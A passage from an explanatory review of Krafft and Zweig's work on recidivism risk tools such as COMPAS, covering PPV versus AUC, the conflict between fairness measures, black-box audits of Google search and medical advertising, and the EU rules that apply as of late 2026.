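*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* quantifies this with the likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders whom a tool flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. For half of the flagged people to reoffend, the ratio has to equal the number of non-reoffenders per reoffender. In Krafft's violent sample that number is 10.5, but COMPAS's ratio at the PPV_k cut is about 2.7. If only 3 per cent of people reoffend violently, the required ratio is about 32. An AUC of 0.70 generally corresponds to ratios below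 5 at the thresholds that agencies use. A stricter threshold can raise the ratio, but *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* argues that at a base rate of 3 per cent, a strict enough threshold would flag very few people and miss most of the violent reoffenders.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a score tracks the outcome it is supposed to predict or something correlated with it, such as age. The results on the COMPAS data cast doubt on whether the scores do more than identify young defendants. ProPublica had already found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score for general recidivism, and 6.4 times as likely to get one for violent recidivism, after adjusting for factors that included criminal history and actual reoffending. This does not make the scores worthless, because age helps predict reoffending,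 but it is unclear what a court gains from 137 questions if a date of birth would provide much of the same information.

Reporting has changed less than Krafft might have hoped. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* notes that many validation studies still publish an AUC without saying how often a "high risk" label is correct. It mentions a statewide study, paid for by the tool's developer, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for predicting violence. Bao and colleagues describe better standards, including a list of 50 items that studies of risk assessment tools should report and guides that recommend checking calibration as well as ranking. Psychologists follow these standards more than criminologists do. An AUC above 0.65 is still considered reasonable for a tool in use.

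*Falsifying Discriminant Validity* reports a wider set of measures, including the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve and the PPV among the top 10 and 25 per cent of scores. The last two are closely related to PPV_k, but an agency can fix the percentage in advance, for instance to match the number of places in a supervision programme, without having to know how many people will reoffend.

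## Fairness measures and black-box audits in the later work

Krafft's thesis is about accuracy and only touches on the dispute over whether COMPAS is fair to black defendants. Zweig and Krafft (2018) analyzed that dispute a year later in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* (roughly, "Fairness and quality of algorithmic decisions"), which appeared in ÖFIT's *(Un)berechenbar?*, a German collection on algorithms in government. The same volume contains a second article by the pair on examining decision-making software from outside, the subject of Krafft's later dissertation.

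### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica found that 44.9 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0 per cent of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black people.

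Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. In its view, a fair score is one that means the same thing for everybody. If 60 per cent of all the people in decile 8 reoffend, then about 60 per cent of the black defendants and 60 per cent of the white defendants in decile 8 should reoffend. COMPAS roughly passes this test. In ProPublica's file, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. (The follow-up error that Barenstein found probably makes both figures too high.)

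Both sides used a fairness measure, a number for comparing a classifier's errors or accuracy between groups. ProPublica used the false positive rate, and Northpointe in effect used the PPV. The two sides could agree on the data and still disagree about whether the tool was fair, so one might naturally ask for a tool that satisfies both measures.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy both

Zweig and Krafft use an example with two groups. In group A, 45 of 105 people (43 per cent) reoffend, and in group B, 45 of 135 (33 per cent) do. A tool has to label everyone as high or low risk, and each label has to mean the same in both groups, as Northpointe demands.

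Everyone starts in the low-risk class. The tool then moves people to the high-risk class in batches of six, each made up of five reoffenders and one non-reoffender. The reoffending rate in the high-risk class is therefore always 5/6, or 83 per cent. Each batch lowers the rate in the low-risk class, and the process stops when that rate reaches about 22 per cent.

| Batches moved | Reoffenders left in group A | Reoffenders left in group B |
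|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 of 105 (42.9%) | 45 of 135 (33.3%) |
| 1 | 40 of 99 (40.4%) | 40 of 129 (31.0%) |
| 2 | 35 of 93 (37.6%) | 35 of 123 (28.5%) |
| 3 | 30 of 87 (34.5%) | 30 of 117 (25.6%) |
| 4 | 25 of 81 (30.9%) | 25 of 111 (22.5%) |
| 5 | 20 of 75 (26.7%) | |
| 6 | 15 of 69 (21.7%) | |

Group A starts with a higher rate, so it needs six batches where group B needs four. The tool has then wrongly flagged 6 of the 60 non-reoffenders in group A (10 per cent) and 4 of the 90 in group B (4.4 per cent). It has missed 15 of the 45 reoffenders in group A and 25 of the 45 in group B. The tool applied the same rule to both groups, yet its errors follow the same pattern that ProPublica found in Florida.

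The reason is visible in the earlier formula for the PPV, rearranged here to give the false positive rate within a single group:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × k1/k2

This gives 2/3 × 1/5 × 3/4 = 1/10 for group A and 4/9 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 2/45 for group B. If the PPV is the same in both groups, the last factor raises the false positive rate in the group with more reoffenders. The tool could offset this by catching a smaller share of that group's reoffenders. For example, stopping after three batches in group A would cut its false positive rate to 5 per cent, close to group B's. But 34 per cent of the people labelled low risk in group A would then reoffend, compared with 22.5 per cent in group B, so the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

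The conflict disappears when the groups reoffend at the same rate. Zweig and Krafft illustrate this with one group in which 12 of 32 people reoffend and another in which 3 of 8 do. The rate is 37.5 per cent in each group, so a tool can satisfy both measures.

Zweig and Krafft credit the general result to Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who proved in 2016 that a risk score cannot meet both kinds of fairness requirement unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Neither condition holds for COMPAS. The proof does not depend on why the base rates differ, so the conflict would remain even if policing caused the whole difference.

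### Who should choose the measure

Zweig and Krafft argue that the choice of measure depends on the social process in which the tool is used, including the consequences of each kind of error, and they do not tell courts which measure to use. They also argue that a small team of computer scientists should not make the choice alone, and that the people affected, or institutions that represent them, should take part. If a situation calls for measures that contradict each other, Zweig and Krafft regard this as a sign that the situation may not be suitable for an algorithm.

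That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Zweig and Krafft themselves point out that human experts face the same contradiction. A judge who decides without software also detains some people needlessly, and the rates can differ between groups in the same way. Removing the software would leave the conflict unresolved and make it harder to see, because nobody may ever calculate the judge's rates.

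Zweig and Krafft have a better argument against software, which is that its rules are fixed. A judge can abandon a prejudice when a case contradicts it, while a finished system applies the same rules to everybody. Retraining the system on new outcomes helps only partly, because some mistakes never show up in the data. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when someone it turned down would have repaid. Zweig and Krafft suggest using several systems built by different teams, so that one team's idea of fairness does not decide every case.

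A more basic objection is that the two measures may not deserve equal weight. In a 2021 article, the philosopher Brian Hedden imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. A predictor uses each coin's bias to predict heads if heads is more likely. It seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms, since it uses the only relevant fact in the same way for everyone.

The predictor's error rates can still differ between the rooms. Suppose one room has ten coins with a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and ten with a 10 per cent chance. The other has ten coins at 60 per cent and ten at 40 per cent. Each room produces ten tails on average, but the predictor wrongly predicts heads for one of those ten in the first room and four in the second. Hedden concludes that unequal false positive rates do not by themselves make a predictor unfair. Of the statistical measures he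 considers, the example rules out all but the requirement that a score mean the same in every group.

This supports Northpointe's measure in principle, but gives weaker support to COMPAS itself. Hedden's predictor uses the true probability for each coin, whereas COMPAS has to estimate each person's probability of reoffending from a questionnaire and a criminal record. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can correspond to the same probability of arrest in both groups but to different probabilities of crime. Neither fairness measure can detect this difference, because both are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were accurate.

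### Examining a system from outside

ProPublica could test COMPAS for fairness, and Krafft could test its accuracy, without knowing its formula. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (roughly, "How society can probe algorithmic decisions"; Krafft and Zweig, 2018) describes this approach as black-box analysis, in which an investigator compares a system's inputs with its outputs to infer how it behaves.

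They present it as an alternative to publishing the code, which can backfire. When Google's founders published their PageRank algorithm in 1998, website owners quickly learned to exploit it. They bought links from trusted sites, set up networks of pages that linked to each other and hid popular search terms on their pages.

The first of the article's two examples is COMPAS, where an investigator can compare each prediction with what the person later did. Krafft and Zweig repeat the thesis's comparison of the AUC and PPV_k. They first describe the AUC of about 0.70 as 70 per cent "correct decisions", which is close to the misreading that Krafft had warned against, and only then define it properly. They also write that judges can tell from years of statistics how large k normally is, which Krafft had doubted in the thesis.

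Google's search engine, the second example, is harder to examine because nobody can say what the correct order of results would be. Krafft and Zweig therefore asked how much the results differ from one user to another. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, describe the method. In the five weeks before Germany's federal election of 24 September 2017, volunteers' computers automatically searched Google every four hours for 16 names of parties and politicians and sent in the results. Six state media authorities commissioned the project, and the news site Spiegel Online was its media partner. (The two accounts give different totals: more than 4,000 people and almost 6 million search results in one, more than 1,500 donors and 8 million records in the other.)

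The results varied little. For a politician's name, two randomly chosen donors' lists differed on average by one or two links. For a party, they differed by three or four, of which one to three were regional. Users in Berlin and Munich, for instance, each saw their own city's branch of the Social Democrats.

Krafft and Zweig conclude that this removes the basis for the "filter bubble" theory in the case of Google's search engine. The writer Eli Pariser had proposed in 2011 that personalised services isolate people by showing them information that suits them. The conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because the donors were volunteers and the searches covered 16 political names during one campaign. Krafft and Zweig acknowledge these limits, call the project a proof of concept, and recommend continuing it with a representative sample and search terms that change.

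Krafft and Zweig also warn against relying on outsiders to find faults in software that the state buys. The COMPAS analysis was possible only because ProPublica had obtained and published the scores and outcomes, and by then courts had been using the tool for years. They call for a standard process to assure the quality of public-sector systems during development and keep evaluating them afterwards.

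Even constant testing from outside may not be enough for some systems. A report by Zweig and Krafft for the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2019), classifies ADM systems by what it requires of them. Class 1 requires constant monitoring by black-box analysis, and class 2 requires an examination of the system's goals. Class 3 permits only systems whose decisions people can follow, and class 4 permits no ADM systems.

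### The dissertation and the stem cell study

Most people with a reason to distrust a system cannot carry out such an analysis. Patient groups, consumer advocates and regulators often know their field well but lack the technical training. Krafft's dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, offers them a process model they can adapt to their questions. Krafft developed and tested it in several studies from different disciplines. It is also meant to show regulators, indirectly, how many resources an outside analysis requires when a platform gives investigators no direct access.

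Krafft and colleagues had already divided a black-box analysis into five steps in a 2020 paper:

1. Choose a form of audit, which depends on the available access to the system.
2. Collect the data.
3. Clean and check the data.
4. Analyse the data.
5. Prepare the results and communicate them.

The choice in the first step limits what investigators can establish in the fourth. If they can send any input and see every output, they can change one detail at a time and observe the effect. Collecting results through volunteers' browsers gives them realistic results, but without all the data the system has about each volunteer.

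The dissertation's abstract gives Google's search results and medical advertising as examples of the process model's use, but does not mention recidivism tools. The dissertation is therefore connected to the master's thesis mainly by method, since Krafft judges a system by its results in both. It would be wrong to describe the process model as an extension of the work on PPV_k.

Krafft's research on medical advertising is an example of a black-box audit. Private clinics sell stem cell treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's with little or no evidence that they work, and some patients have been seriously harmed or have died. Google announced that it would ban advertisements for unproven treatments from 1 October 2019. Reber, Krafft and colleagues (2020), in *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries*, checked whether such advertisements still appeared.

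The team wrote a browser plug-in that searched Google for disease names combined with stem cell or clinical terms. It ran every four hours and whenever the browser started, and sent the results and advertisements to a server in Kaiserslautern. Volunteers stated their country and whether a disease affected them, and those who were unaffected served as a control group. The team also ran bots on rented servers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia as a baseline.

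The published analysis covers Parkinson's disease, from 30 September 2019 to 11 February 2020. There were 162 registered participants, including 24 bots, and 102 of the 162 sent data. They supplied 177,756 sets of results containing 21,188 advertisements. Some advertisements came from private clinics that offered unproven treatments, so the ban had not removed all advertisements of this kind. Others came from charities such as Parkinson's UK.

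Reber and colleagues also report that stem cell advertisements did not become less frequent during the study. This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because data collection began only one day before the ban did and the daily number of donations did not settle until mid-November. The study can show that the ban did not stop all the advertisements, but not how many it stopped.

Patients and carers also received more advertisements, an average of 0.76 per donation, compared with 0.10 for the control group and 0.05 for the bots. Google's advertising system may have identified people affected by Parkinson's and shown them more advertisements. But they did not receive a larger share of the most problematic ones, and the study could not determine why the groups differed. The sample was small, partly because people with Parkinson's tend to be older and are harder to recruit for a study that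 requires a browser plug-in.

*Crucial Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses* (2021) draws on this study and others to describe the obstacles to producing evidence reliable enough to hold a company to account. In the dissertation, Krafft likewise accepts that black-box methods cannot overcome some limits. He asks lawmakers for stronger rights for the people whose data a system processes, suitable interfaces for investigators, legal certainty for black-box analyses, and continuous monitoring by a watchdog.

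### EU law in late 2026

EU law partly meets these demands, more so for search engines than for courts. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025. Researchers studying a systemic risk could use it to ask Google for the kind of data that Reber and colleagues had to gather through volunteers' browsers. The act also requires these companies to keep a public archive of advertisements and pay for an annual independent audit. These rules do not cover software that courts use to assess defendants.

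Individuals have gained somewhat stronger rights. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. Such an explanation can help one person contest a decision, but an investigator needs data on many people to find out whether errors affect some groups more than others. Legal certainty has improved least. EU law provides no general right to test a system from outside, so investigators who use bots or plug-ins without a platform's approval may still breach its terms of service.

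The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. Tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, but not solely by profiling, count as "high-risk" and are legal under certain conditions. A tool like COMPAS could be banned or classed as high-risk, depending on what information it used and how much an official relied on the score.

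For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Vendors of reoffending tools mostly assess their own compliance, and the police enter their systems in a section of the EU register that the public cannot see. An outside investigator would therefore still struggle to obtain the records that made Krafft's analysis possible.

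Article 15 of the Act also requires vendors to state a system's accuracy and the measures they used to calculate it. It does not specify which measure to use, so a vendor could comply by reporting an AUC without a PPV.
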